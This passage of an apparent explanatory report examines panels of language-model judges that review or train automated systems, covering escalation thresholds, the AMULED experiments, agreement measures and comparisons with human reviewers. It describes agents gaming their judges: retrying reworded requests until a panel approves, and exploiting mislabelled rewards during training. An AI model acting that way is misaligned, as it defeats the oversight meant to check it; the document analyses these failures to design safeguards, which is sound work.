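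| Escalate if the mean is below | Objectionable decisions flagged | Acceptable decisions flagged | Reviews a day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 (50%) | 99 (1%) | 149 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 80 (80%) | 495 (5%) | 575 | 14% |
| 0.6 | 95 (95%) | 1,980 (20%) | 2,075 | 5% |

If a review costs €5 and catching an objectionable decision saves €200 on average, a review pays for itself when the chance that the decision is objectionable exceeds 5/200, or 2.5%. Moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 426 reviews and catches 30 more objectionable decisions, or 7% of the added cases, so the extra reviews are worth the money. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds another 1,500 reviews but catches only 15 more, or 1%, so these reviews cost more than they save. The operator needs reviewed cases to do this calculation, because a mean score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance that people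 would object.

A threshold on the mean alone would let the triage decision through, since its mean score was 0.56. The operator could also escalate any decision with a single very low score or a wide spread of scores, but every extra trigger adds false alarms. For example, the five-judge veto that wrongly blocks 23% of acceptable decisions would send about 2,240 acceptable decisions a day to people for review.

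Another approach, presented in *Trust or Escalate* (2024), is to accept a model's answer only when the model is confident enough, and otherwise pass the case to a stronger model. The user chooses a level of agreement with people, and the method guarantees that level for the cases it answers. On a subset of Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement. The method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while answering almost 80% of the cases, even with cheaper models such as Mistral-7B. The remaining cases would go to people.

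This result concerns general preferences, and a guarantee of 80% agreement would do little for the traffic system. If people object to only 1% of decisions, a panel that approved everything would agree with them 99% of the time. A useful guarantee would limit the share of objectionable decisions that the panel approves. If the panel left a fifth of the cases unanswered, it would also send 2,000 decisions a day to reviewers.

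Confidence may be a poor signal on moral questions. *Dropouts in Confidence*, by Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, reports that people are markedly uncertain about moral dilemmas, while language models tend to be overconfident. An overconfident judge would rarely escalate the cases that people find hardest. Agreement within the panel has a similar weakness, since Kohli found that even unanimous judges can be wrong. A designer can check whether confidence is a useful signal by grouping past cases by confidence and comparing how often reviewers overturned the verdict in each group.

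### Checking decisions beforehand

The ambulance in Bologna was 14 seconds away. A panel might answer in that time, but a human reviewer could not, so the designer has to choose in advance what happens to a decision the panel escalates. Keeping the normal light cycle delays the ambulance, and the panel has not evaluated that choice either, though it may look cautious.

At the rates in the first example, checking decisions before they take effect would stop 80 objectionable ones a day and delay 495 acceptable ones, about six for each correct stop. That ratio might be reasonable for deleting a patient's records, which can wait an hour and is hard to undo. It is probably too high for traffic lights, where most decisions are better reviewed afterwards.

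A software agent that can retry after a refusal has more chances to get an objectionable action approved. If the panel wrongly approves such an action 20% of the time, and each reworded request has an independent chance of approval, the probability of at least one approval in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The attempts would not be fully independent in practice, but a designer should still limit them and send repeated requests to a person.

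### AMULED's two tasks

Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2026) report the most detailed experiments on training with a panel in *AMULED*, the journal version of their preprint. They used the five judges and the fusion rule described earlier to train software agents in two simple simulations.

In the first task, a robot must fetch milk without waking sleeping babies. It starts in one corner of a grid, and the milk is in the opposite corner. Of the 11 babies in the room, five are crying and six are asleep. The shortest route takes 14 moves, and 3,432 routes have that length, so a good robot can usually pass the crying babies and avoid the sleeping ones without losing time.

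In the second, a car drives on a five-lane road for 300 time steps, faster than the traffic around it. Its main goal is to avoid collisions. It should also change lanes as little as possible and rescue grandmothers trapped in the traffic, which it does by driving through their positions. The car knows only the distance to the nearest car and the nearest grandmother in its own lane and the two beside it. The goals can conflict because a grandmother may be in a lane where the car would crash.

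Training has two stages. The agent first learns the main goal alone, which gives it an original policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each action in each situation. Dubey and colleagues then train a copy of that policy with a new reward at each step:

reward = panel's combined belief in the chosen action − *λ* × *D*(new policy, original policy)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the sum, over all actions, of the new probability times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. The constant *λ* sets how heavily this movement is penalized, and a value of 2.5 gave the best balance in tests.

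If the original robot goes up or right with equal probability, changing this to 60% and 40% gives a divergence of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.05. Changing it to 90% and 10% gives a divergence of 0.37 and a penalty of 0.92. The panel's reward for one move cannot exceed 1, so the penalty for a large change can offset most of even the highest reward.

The penalty has to preserve the agent's original skill, because the second stage no longer rewards the agent for reaching the milk or avoiding crashes. Without the penalty, the robot might also learn to wander, since the panel's reward is never negative and taking more steps would earn more reward.

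### Results of the training

Dubey and colleagues compared AMULED with the original agent, with agents trained on hand-written rewards, and with agents trained on what they call "human" feedback. This feedback came from simulated policies, not people. The policies followed ethical rules the researchers wrote and gave higher probabilities to actions that served the secondary goals.

The hand-written rewards in the milk task were +1 for passing a crying baby and −1 for passing a sleeping one. In the driving task, they were 400 for each rescue and 20 for each step without a lane change. The table shows averages from 50 runs.

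| Source of training | Steps to milk | Crying babies calmed | Sleeping babies woken | Collisions | Lane changes | Rescues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main goal only | 14.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 16.2 | 5.9 |
| Hand-written rewards | 14.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 167.1 | 19.1 |
| Simulated "human" feedback | 14.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 52.9 | 9.8 |
| AMULED | 14.2 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 54.2 | 13.6 |
| Consequentialist judge | 14.0 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 6.9 |
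| Deontological judge | 14.1 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 75.6 | 9.4 |
| Virtue judge | 14.0 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 4.1 | 74.5 | 14.7 |
| Care judge | 14.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 60.0 | 12.0 |
| Social justice judge | 16.0 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 68.0 | 14.3 |

The panel changed the agents' behaviour. AMULED's robot woke far fewer babies than the original and took almost no extra steps. AMULED's car rescued more than twice as many people as the original car but had twice as many collisions.

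The abstract's main figures include 63.1% more crying babies calmed and 38.4% more people rescued. They look more impressive because the comparison is with the simulated "human" agent. The abstract also reports a 5.1% increase in path length, but the results show a decrease from 14.9 steps to 14.2.

Combining positions helped in the driving task but not in the milk task, where the care judge alone did as well as the whole panel. In the driving task, each judge on its own produced significantly more collisions than the panel, though the virtue, care and social justice judges did not differ significantly from it in rescues.

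Hand-written rewards worked best in the milk task, where the goals rarely conflict and a simple formula captures them. In the driving task, a hand-written reward of 400 for a rescue produced a car that drove recklessly and had 12.5 collisions. A panel may be most useful where designers do not know how to weigh the goals, although better hand-written weights might also have fixed this car.

GPT-4o-mini's weak spatial reasoning matters more in training than in flagging decisions, because a wrong verdict during training can reward the robot for waking a baby. Dubey and colleagues say this weakness is why AMULED does not always find an ideal path.

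### Aggregation rules and language models

The journal version claims that AMULED's fusion rule outperforms simpler ones. Its own significance tests support this only in part.

| Rule | Steps to milk | Crying babies calmed | Sleeping babies woken | Collisions | Lane changes | Rescues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMULED's fusion | 14.2 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 54.2 | 13.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.0 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 42.5* | 13.5 |
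| Maximum belief | 14.8 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 36.2* | 10.5* |
| Mean belief | 14.0 | 4.0* | 1.5* | 2.0 | 33.6* | 12.2 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from AMULED. Fusion did better than the mean with the babies and better than the maximum in rescues. But a majority vote was not significantly worse than fusion on any of the six measures, and it produced fewer lane changes. The tests may have missed small differences, but these results give a designer little reason to prefer the complicated fusion rule to a vote.

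The choice of language model often made a larger difference. With Mistral NeMo as the judge, the robot calmed only 2.2 crying babies, fewer than the original robot did, and woke 2.8 sleeping ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the car had 16.1 collisions. The larger Llama 3.1 70B matched GPT-4o-mini on collisions (2.0) and needed only 23.0 lane changes, but its robot took 20 steps to reach the milk. Dubey and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini follows the assigned positions more reliably, though they did not test this directly. All four models are now old.

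The journal version of the preprint by Dubey and colleagues adds exact figures, significance tests and the experiment with *λ*, but it still has no human participants. It describes the simulated "human" policies as a proxy for ground truth, which is awkward because AMULED is supposed to be better than them. The experiments measure both against goals the researchers chose, such as waking fewer babies, so they cannot show whether people would find the agents' behaviour ethical. Dubey and colleagues call their validation technical and leave real people's judgements of the agents to later work. They recommend the method for routine, low-stakes tasks, such as a kitchen robot's.

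### Other training on moral feedback from models

Before language models supplied the feedback, Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the moral scores for their agents by hand, so anyone could check the scores for mistakes. Feedback from a model covers far more situations, but its mistakes are harder to find in advance.

Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026), in *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, built a separate reward for each of the five areas in the Hendrycks collection. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared pairs of written justifications and chose the one that better fitted the theory. The researchers trained a small model, Pythia-410M, to predict those choices, then used its predictions as the reward for training another model, Flan-T5-XL, to answer moral questions and justify its answers. In a second version, the open model GPT-OSS gave the rewards directly.

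| Area | Untrained | Trained on labelled examples | Rewards from Pythia | Rewards from GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 52.0% | 62.7% | 52.3% | 51.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 55.5% | 78.6% | 56.4% | 56.6% |
| Utilitarianism | 33.3% | 96.9% | 32.2% | 33.6% |
| Deontology | 51.2% | 48.5% | 51.9% | 51.4% |
| Justice | 57.9% | 61.5% | 59.5% | 57.0% |

The percentages are the share of answers that matched the human labels. Ordinary training on labelled examples improved accuracy in four areas, although the utilitarian result is inflated because an option's position revealed the answer. Training with either kind of reward left accuracy roughly unchanged.

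Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what the designer wanted. Their evidence fits a simpler failure at least as well. The model trained on rewards from the Pythia reward models seems not to have learned to score well on them. A system that hacks its reward should get high scores, but the reward models rated that model's answers below those of the model trained on labelled examples in all five areas, though only narrowly in virtue ethics and justice.

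The judges were also less reliable than the paper suggests. The justice reward model preferred the justification labelled as worse in 93.75% of pairs, but the paper reports this as 93.75% accuracy. The researchers inverted the accuracy figures for justice and virtue because the "rejected" justifications in these two areas were more detailed. Both reward models may simply have learned to favour detail, and a system trained on them could get higher rewards by writing longer answers.

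A clearer case of a system exploiting a judge's mistake comes from text-based adventure games. In *Patronus*, Sagar trained agents on five such games. The agents received moral scores for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five dimensions of a psychological account of morality called Moral Foundations Theory. Before play, the language model Qwen3-14B labelled situations in the games as showing one of these virtues, its opposite vice, or neither. During play, the program raised the value of actions that led to virtues and lowered the value of those that led to vices.

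Qwen3-14B labelled every situation three times and was highly consistent. But when Sagar checked 150 of the labels, he fully agreed with 70.7% and completely disagreed with 19.3%. High consistency therefore did not ensure that the labels were correct, at least by this one rater's judgment.

When a player tries to enter a dangerous area in the game *Enchanter*, the game blocks the move and prints a warning. Qwen3-14B mistakenly labelled this warning as an act of care, so an agent could earn credit by walking toward danger. The agent with a "moderate" moral profile did this the most. It averaged 2.65 care points, compared with 2.07 for the agent with a "liberal" profile, although the liberal profile gave care more weight. Without *Enchanter*, the averages fell to 0.0025 and 0.0030.

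The method still had some benefit. Relative to its progress, an agent that weighted the five dimensions equally committed about a third as many vices as one without moral scores, and this held when *Enchanter* was excluded. It also completed almost as much of the games (6.29% compared with 6.55%). However, the same Qwen3-14B labels were used to guide the agents and to count their vices, so any wrong act the model had failed to label would be missing from both the guidance and the count.

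### Why training is harder on a panel than review

When a panel reviews decisions, the system that made them has usually not adapted to the panel, so the panel's mistakes affect roughly the same share of decisions as in testing. But training the system on the panel's scores moves it toward whatever gets a high score, including actions that the panel overrates.

Suppose the panel mistakenly gives the highest possible score to 1% of bad actions. A system that proposes one bad action without regard to the panel has a 1% chance of getting that score. If the mistakes are independent, a system that searches through 100 different bad actions has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of finding at least one that the panel overrates, even though the panel's error rate is still 1%.

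Extra judges give little protection if they share their mistakes. If every judge overlooks the same cyclist, the score stays high, and training steers the system toward such cases. AMULED is especially vulnerable because its five judges all use the same model. The penalty for departing from the original policy limits how far training can push the system toward these mistakes, but it also limits how much the system can improve.

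The same thing can happen more slowly in review. If engineers adjust a traffic system every month until the number of flags falls, they are training the system against the panel by hand. Fewer flags could then mean that the decisions are better or that they have faults the panel does not detect.

A designer can guard against the system exploiting the panel by keeping some judges out of training, preferably ones that use different models, and having them score the trained system's decisions. Because different models share many mistakes, people should also review a random sample of those decisions, along with some that scored highest. If the training panel's score keeps rising while the reviewers' approval stays flat or falls, the system is probably exploiting the panel, and the designer should go back to an earlier version.

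## Testing the panel against human judgements

Human reviewers can check the panel as well as the system it evaluates. They can test whether each judge applies its ethical theory as an expert in that theory would, whether the combined verdict matches the verdict of people who have thought about the case, and whether the judges disagree about the same decisions that people disagree about.

A panel can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Suppose all five judges in the triage example apply their theories perfectly, and the majority approves reading pharmacy records without consent. If most patients object, the cause is the aggregation rule or the choice of positions, and rewriting the prompts won't help. Five copies of one model with no assigned position might match majority opinion more closely, but they would probably be unanimous even on cases that split the public.

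### Whose judgements to use

A *reference judgement* is the human verdict, or the distribution of human verdicts, that a designer compares the panel with. Who should supply it depends on the question.

Ethicists are the natural reference for testing individual judges, because only people who know a theory well can say what it implies. They have less claim to authority over the panel's combined verdict, since lay raters in a study by Kilov and colleagues did not significantly prefer philosophers' responses to the public's.

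The public has a better claim to set the standard when a decision affects everyone, as with traffic lights. Domain professionals know things that outsiders do not, such as what a "yellow" ambulance call means and how much 12 seconds matters to the patient, but they may also be used to practices that outsiders would question. People affected by the system, such as slow walkers or patients, know best how a decision harms them, but they also have a stake in the answer.

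Pooling judgements from different groups can hide disagreement between them. If 80% of nurses and 30% of patients accept a decision, and the two groups are the same size, the pooled figure of 55% describes neither group. A designer should report each group's judgements separately and decide openly whose verdict counts.

The human reviewers should work from the system's full record and answer separately, before they see the panel's verdict. They should also have a chance to reconsider. Having more reviewers gives a more precise estimate of the share who object. With three, that share can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1, while with 100, an even split has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

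### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is the percentage of decisions on which the panel and the reviewers give the same verdict. It makes a panel look better than it is when nearly all the decisions are acceptable, as in this invented test of 100 decisions.

| | Reviewers accept | Reviewers object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel accepts | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| Panel objects | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

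The panel agreed with the reviewers on 90% of the decisions, but a panel that approved everything would have agreed with them on 94%. The reviewers objected to six decisions, and the panel objected to only one of these. Its other five objections were to decisions the reviewers had accepted.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

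kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the panel and the reviewers would agree if they kept their overall acceptance rates but gave their verdicts independently. Both accept 94% of decisions, so by chance they would both accept 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% and both object to 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%, for a total of 88.72%. With observed agreement of 90%, kappa is (0.900 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

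If the reviewers had objected to half of the decisions, and the panel had made five mistakes in each direction, raw agreement would still be 90%. Chance agreement would be only 50%, so kappa would be 0.80.

Because kappa depends on how common objections are, it can also make a useful panel look poor. The traffic panel from the previous section flagged 80% of objectionable decisions and 5% of acceptable ones. Its kappa would be 0.75 on a test set with equal numbers of each, but 0.22 on real traffic, where 1% of decisions are objectionable. A designer should publish the four counts in the table along with kappa, so that readers can see how many objections the panel missed.

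Two kappas are also hard to compare unless the researchers calculated them the same way. Machidon and colleagues, who tested models on 500 moral questions, report kappas of about 0.85 between leading models and the majority of their annotators, but only 0.755 among the annotators themselves. Raw agreement was almost the same in both comparisons, at 88% to 89%, so the higher kappa is weak evidence that the models agree with people better than people agree with one another. The two kappas imply very different levels of chance agreement, about 22% for the models and 51% for the annotators. This may be because the model kappa pools the labels from five kinds of question into one long list of categories, which makes a chance match less likely. With chance agreement at 51%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's raw agreement of 88.9% would give a kappa of about 0.77.

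### Judges and experts

Test cases with known answers can show whether a judge follows a simple version of a theory, but harder cases need an expert's reading. The most informative study of this kind is *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026), which used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as the standard. Two of the researchers, with backgrounds in human rights, political science and ethics, wrote 1,124 questions covering all 30 articles and put them to four chatbots. They then labelled the 4,496 answers as aligned with the Declaration, misaligned, partially aligned or not applicable.

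The annotators labelled answers according to what the Declaration implies, which may differ from what they found persuasive. One question was whether a state may accept a death-row prisoner's offer to take part in medical experiments. ChatGPT's answer was yes, on the grounds of respect for the prisoner's autonomy. The annotators labelled this answer misaligned because, under international human rights law, consent cannot make such an experiment legitimate.

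Four language models then judged the same answers, with prompts that told them to act as experts on the Declaration. These prompts come close to giving a judge a normative position, although the models judged chatbot answers rather than automated decisions. The table gives results for a prompt that named principles such as dignity and non-discrimination. The agreement and kappa figures are calculated from the paper's counts.

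| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa | Misaligned answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89% | 0.76 | 90% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89% | 0.74 | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 0.73 | 82% |
| Fanar-C-2-27B | 85% | 0.34 | 26% |

Fanar, a Qatari model, came within four points of the others on raw agreement but missed three quarters of the misaligned answers. Its safety filter also blocked judgements on about a third of the cases, disproportionately the misaligned ones. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt raised its detection rate to 45%. GPT-4o-mini had the best result with those examples, a weighted F1 score of 89.8% (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms).

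Most of the judges did only slightly better when the prompt named the principles than when it just mentioned the Declaration. The Declaration's text was probably in the models' training data. A hospital's own ethics policy would not be, so a judge applying it might depend much more on the prompt.

Several features of the test favoured the judges. Raad and colleagues excluded the partially aligned answers, about 18% of the total, from these comparisons. The two annotators had also written the questions. When each relabelled some of the answers the other had labelled, 270 in all, they agreed on 81.9%, this time with partial alignment as a third option. A second expert may therefore have agreed with the judge on some of the answers counted as errors.

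Migliarini and colleagues' comparison of models with ethicists provides less evidence than its size suggests. Three professors and sixteen models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and much smaller open models, each read 30 everyday scenarios. For each scenario, they chose the most applicable of three theories, judged whether the action was acceptable under that theory, and gave a short explanation.

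| Scenario | Models' most common theory | Ethicists' most common theory | Models who accept | Ethicists who accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a postal clerk give out queue numbers when the system fails | Utilitarianism (7 of 16) | Virtue ethics (2 of 3) | 16 of 16 | 3 of 3 |
| Giving a small sum to Wikipedia | Utilitarianism (8 of 16) | Utilitarianism (3 of 3) | 15 of 16 | 2 of 3 |
| Handing a lost wallet with €1,000 to the police | Deontology (12 of 16) | Deontology (2 of 3) | 16 of 16 | 2 of 3 |

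The study's two main figures, 73.3% for the choice of ethical theory and 86.7% for acceptability, measure how far the models agreed with one another. The paper doesn't report how often the models matched the ethicists overall. The meaning of a yes on acceptability also depends on the theory chosen, so a model that chose utilitarianism and a professor who chose virtue ethics answered different questions.

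The researchers did not assign the models a theory, so the study does not test whether they can follow one. The closest evidence is a manual check of 180 explanations, done after outliers were removed, in which over 90% fitted the theory the model had picked. But a model that chooses its own theory can pick one that suits its answer, which a panel judge told to apply utilitarianism cannot do.

### The Automated Parliaments test

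Ouwerx and colleagues tested three assigned theories (deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics) in their experiment on the parliament's evaluators, using 20 questions. The evaluators' scores had, on average, 57.3% less error than a baseline's.

This improvement proves little, because the baseline gave a single score for three targets. Suppose an answer should score 0.1 for deontology, 0.5 for virtue ethics and 0.9 for utilitarianism. A model that can give only one number does best with 0.5, which is wrong by 0.4 for two of the three theories. Three separate evaluators can get all three right. Much of the improvement could come from this difference in format, even if the evaluators applied the theories no better than the baseline did.

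The evaluators also saw scored examples, while the baseline did not. A fairer comparison would give one model the same examples and ask it for all three scores in a single reply. If separate evaluators still came closer to the targets, that would be evidence for using them. But the comparison would measure only how well they score each theory, not whether people accept the parliament's final choice.

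### The combined verdict

No published study appears to have compared the verdicts of a panel of language models, each prompted to judge from an assigned position, with considered human verdicts on automated decisions. The closest are a small study by Takeshita and colleagues, which compared a combination of three fine-tuned models with philosophy students, and Kohli's panel study, which did not involve moral questions.

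Results for single models cannot show how well a panel agrees with people, because that depends on which mistakes its members share. In the data of Machidon and colleagues, the three leading models each differed from the human majority on about 11.4% of questions, and any two of them both differed on about 7.0%. If all three differed on the same 7.0% of questions, their majority vote would match people 93% of the time. If as many of the shared errors as possible involved only two of the three models, it would match people only 84% of the time, less often than any one of the models. The paper does not report which case is closer to what happened.

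Averages across kinds of question can also mislead. Gemma 12B, a small open model, matched the human majority on 78.5% of all the questions but on only 50.5% of the utilitarian ones, which is about the rate expected from guessing, since each had two options. The three leading models each did worst on either justice or virtue ethics, with 82% to 85% agreement.

A panel could also agree with people on every step except the last. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. The cases came from an earlier study of people's views on kidney transplants. In each case, two patients need the same kidney, and one has a habit, such as heavy drinking or smoking, that may have contributed to the illness.

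People and models rated this patient almost equally responsible for the habit, with averages of 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. They disagreed about whether that should affect who got the kidney. Given a choice of either patient or a random draw, 67.6% of people chose the patient without the habit. Models with extended reasoning did so 9.4% of the time and the others 24.7%, and most configurations nearly always chose the random draw. On a 7-point scale of unfairness, models gave a decision based on the habit an average of 5.6, compared with 3.9 for people.

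Whether the patient could have known about the health risk also affected the models' choices much more than people's. Models without extended reasoning favoured the other patient in 37.4% of cases when the patient knew the risk, and in 12.6% when the patient had no access to information about it.

Testing only judgements of responsibility would have shown near-perfect agreement. A designer should therefore compare verdicts on the decision itself, since the triage tool allocates care. The study also shows that the choice of reference matters. Hosseini and colleagues stress that there is no consensus that past behaviour should affect who gets treatment. A hospital with a policy of ignoring such behaviour might prefer the models' answers to the public's.

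### Same verdict, different reasons

In the study by Machidon and colleagues, people's and models' reasons diverged most clearly on the deontology questions, where someone offers an excuse for not doing a duty. Annotators most often described the excuse as irrelevant to the duty (37.9% of their answers), while the three leading models most often called it morally wrong (57.0%). Annotators cited keeping promises more than any other principle in these questions (26.9%), and the models cited it far less.

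Differences in the reasons behind a verdict may not matter until a new kind of case arrives. Suppose a clinic's scheduling tool breaks a promise to a patient by moving an appointment, without harming anyone. A reviewer who cares about promises would object, but a model that rejects only harmful decisions would approve. The two could still have agreed on every earlier case if all the earlier broken promises had also caused harm. A test set should therefore include cases in which one such consideration is present without the other.

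Agreement on verdicts is also a poor guide to which model's reasons are closer to people's. Claude and Gemini matched the human majority almost equally often, but Gemini's choice of reasons differed considerably more from the annotators'. These are stated reasons, and the study does not establish that they caused the verdicts.

Some researchers compare a model's reasons with a checklist written by experts. For each case in MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas that Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for what a good analysis should include. Strong models met only about 60% to 75% of them. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that these scores understate what the models can do.

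The researchers first asked the models to write criteria, as the philosophers had done. On 100 cases, the lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' lists. The researchers then examined the wording of the philosophers' criteria and found that many combined several demands or required one particular line of argument, contrary to the benchmark's instructions. GPT-5.4 rewrote the criteria it judged too specific, 44% of the total, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. After this revision, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

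Faults in an expert reference can thus look like faults in the models. But the correction has its own weakness, because models decided which criteria were too demanding and rewrote them. The new criteria also barely separate strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Either small models analyse these dilemmas about as well as large ones, or the rewritten checklist is now too easy to show a difference.

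Zhu and Lazar also point out that nobody had measured how well people do on MoReBench's original task, so it is unclear whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a competent human analysis. A panel's score has the same problem, which a designer can avoid by having extra human reviewers do exactly the same task as the judges.

### Single models or panels

| Study | What the researchers compared | Human reference |
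|---|---|---|
| Raad and colleagues | Four judges, one at a time | Labels from two of the researchers |
| Migliarini and colleagues | Agreement among 16 models, with no combined verdict | Three ethics professors |
| Ouwerx and colleagues | Three evaluators, each scored on its own theory | Target scores for each theory |
| Machidon and colleagues | Seven models, one at a time | Three annotators per question |
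| Hosseini and colleagues | 12 models in 19 configurations, one at a time | Participants in an earlier study |
| Zhu and Lazar | Checklists and analyses from individual models | Philosophers' checklists |

None of these studies measured how often a panel's combined verdict matched human judgements, so a designer has to run that comparison on the panel's own decisions.

### Could the panel replace a reviewer?

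A fixed pass mark, such as 85% agreement, makes little sense when people disagree. In Machidon and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators agreed 88.1% of the time. With three annotators and two possible answers, this means they were unanimous on about 82% of questions and each matched the majority about 94% of the time. The best models matched the majority 89% of the time, but the comparison is unfair to them because each annotator's own vote helped decide the majority.

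A fairer test is to leave out one reviewer at a time and check whether the panel or the missing reviewer agrees more with the others. In this invented example, five reviewers and a panel judged the same 200 decisions.

| Reviewer left out | That reviewer's agreement with the other four | The panel's agreement with the same four |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 81% |
| B | 80% | 82% |
| C | 85% | 80% |
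| D | 78% | 82% |
| E | 73% | 83% |

The panel agrees with the remaining reviewers more than B, D and E do, and less than A and C do. A designer could require the panel to beat more than half of the reviewers, and might add a small allowance to its score because it is cheaper than human reviewers. The designer should set either rule before anyone sees the results. With 200 decisions, a difference of two points could easily be due to chance, so B's row alone doesn't prove that the panel does better than B.

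This test gives higher scores to reviewers who agree with the others. E may score low because E is careless, or because E is the only reviewer who takes consent seriously. If E consistently objects when the triage tool uses private data, replacing E with the panel would raise average agreement but remove that objection. The designer should read E's reasons before treating the low score as a fault.

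A combined verdict also has an advantage over any individual's, because some random errors cancel out. If the hospital's alternative to the panel is a committee of three people, the test should compare the panel with the majority vote of three reviewers. That requires more than five reviewers, because enough others must remain to serve as the reference.

### Does the panel disagree where people do?

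If a hospital escalates decisions because its model judges disagree, those should be decisions that people disagree about too. To test this, a designer can label a decision contested when at least a quarter of the human reviewers are in the minority, and then compare that label with the panel's votes. The figures below are invented.

| | Judges mostly agree | Judges are split | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
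| Reviewers mostly agree | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Reviewers are split | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Here, a split panel is some evidence that people are divided too. People are divided on 40% of the decisions that split the panel, compared with 25% of all decisions. But the panel agreed on 30 of the 50 decisions that divided people, so escalating only when the panel splits would miss most of them.

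The panel's votes need not divide in the same proportions as the human votes. A panel with one judge for each of five positions gives each position 20% of the votes, whether 2% or 60% of the public would reason that way. Escalation requires only that the judges split more often when people do.

Published evidence on this point is limited. Migliarini and colleagues recommend treating disagreement among models as a reason to escalate. They name 11 of their 30 scenarios in which models and ethicists were similarly united or divided, but report no correlation across all 30. On a yes-or-no question, three ethicists can only be unanimous or split two to one, which is a very coarse measure of how contested a scenario is.

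Experts in the study by Raad and colleagues found something for and against each of the partially aligned answers, but the judges had to call them aligned or misaligned. Under the longer prompt, GPT-4o-mini called 62% of them misaligned, Gemini 55%, Grok 47% and Fanar 9%. A panel of all four would often split on such cases, as a designer would want. However, the judges kept the same order from strictest to most lenient when the prompt included examples, so some of the splits would reflect each model's usual strictness rather than the case itself. A panel of lenient judges would approve many of these answers unanimously.

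The kidney cases show the opposite problem. About two thirds of people chose the patient without the harmful habit, and most of the rest chose a random draw. A panel made up of most of the tested models would be nearly unanimous for the draw, so it would not escalate a decision that clearly divides people. Zhu and Lazar cite *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo and colleagues, 2026) as evidence of a gap between the value profiles of people and models. Kwon and colleagues' finding that models are overconfident about moral dilemmas fits the same pattern.

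### Agreement and moral correctness

A verdict could agree perfectly with people's judgements and still be wrong, since majorities have approved of serious wrongs. Snoswell and colleagues raise this objection against most of the field. Of the 69 evaluations in their survey, 52 compare a model's verdicts with a reference standard, and only 10 assess whether the verdicts are reasonable. They consider it a mistake to treat one answer as the truth when a question has several reasonable answers.

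They add that there is no neutral way to combine many people's opinions into one reference. Different methods give different results, and the combined opinion can be inconsistent even when every individual is consistent. Suppose three reviewers all hold that the longer green light in Bologna is unacceptable only if it put the pedestrian at real risk and the software had a safer option.

| | Real risk? | Safer option? | Unacceptable? |
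|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the reviewers believes there was a real risk, and a majority believes there was a safer option. All of them agree that a decision is unacceptable if both are true, yet a majority votes that this one was acceptable. A panel that answers "unacceptable" therefore agrees with the reviewers' majority votes on the facts but contradicts their majority vote on the verdict.

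Snoswell and colleagues propose testing whether an evaluator is reasonable rather than whether it finds a single right answer. A reasonable evaluator reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can support them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. Few evaluations come close to this standard. Of the 69 papers, 27 assess the quality of a model's reasons, but none investigates whether those reasons produced the verdict.

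The objection is strong against using agreement as a score for moral correctness, but much weaker against using disagreement to find faults. Snoswell and colleagues make an exception for extreme cases, and we don't need a complete moral theory to see that a human-rights judge that misses three quarters of violations is failing. If 95% of reviewers object to a decision and the panel approves it unanimously, someone should find out why. The judges may have overlooked a person, misread a number, or given a defensible reason that the reviewers had not considered.

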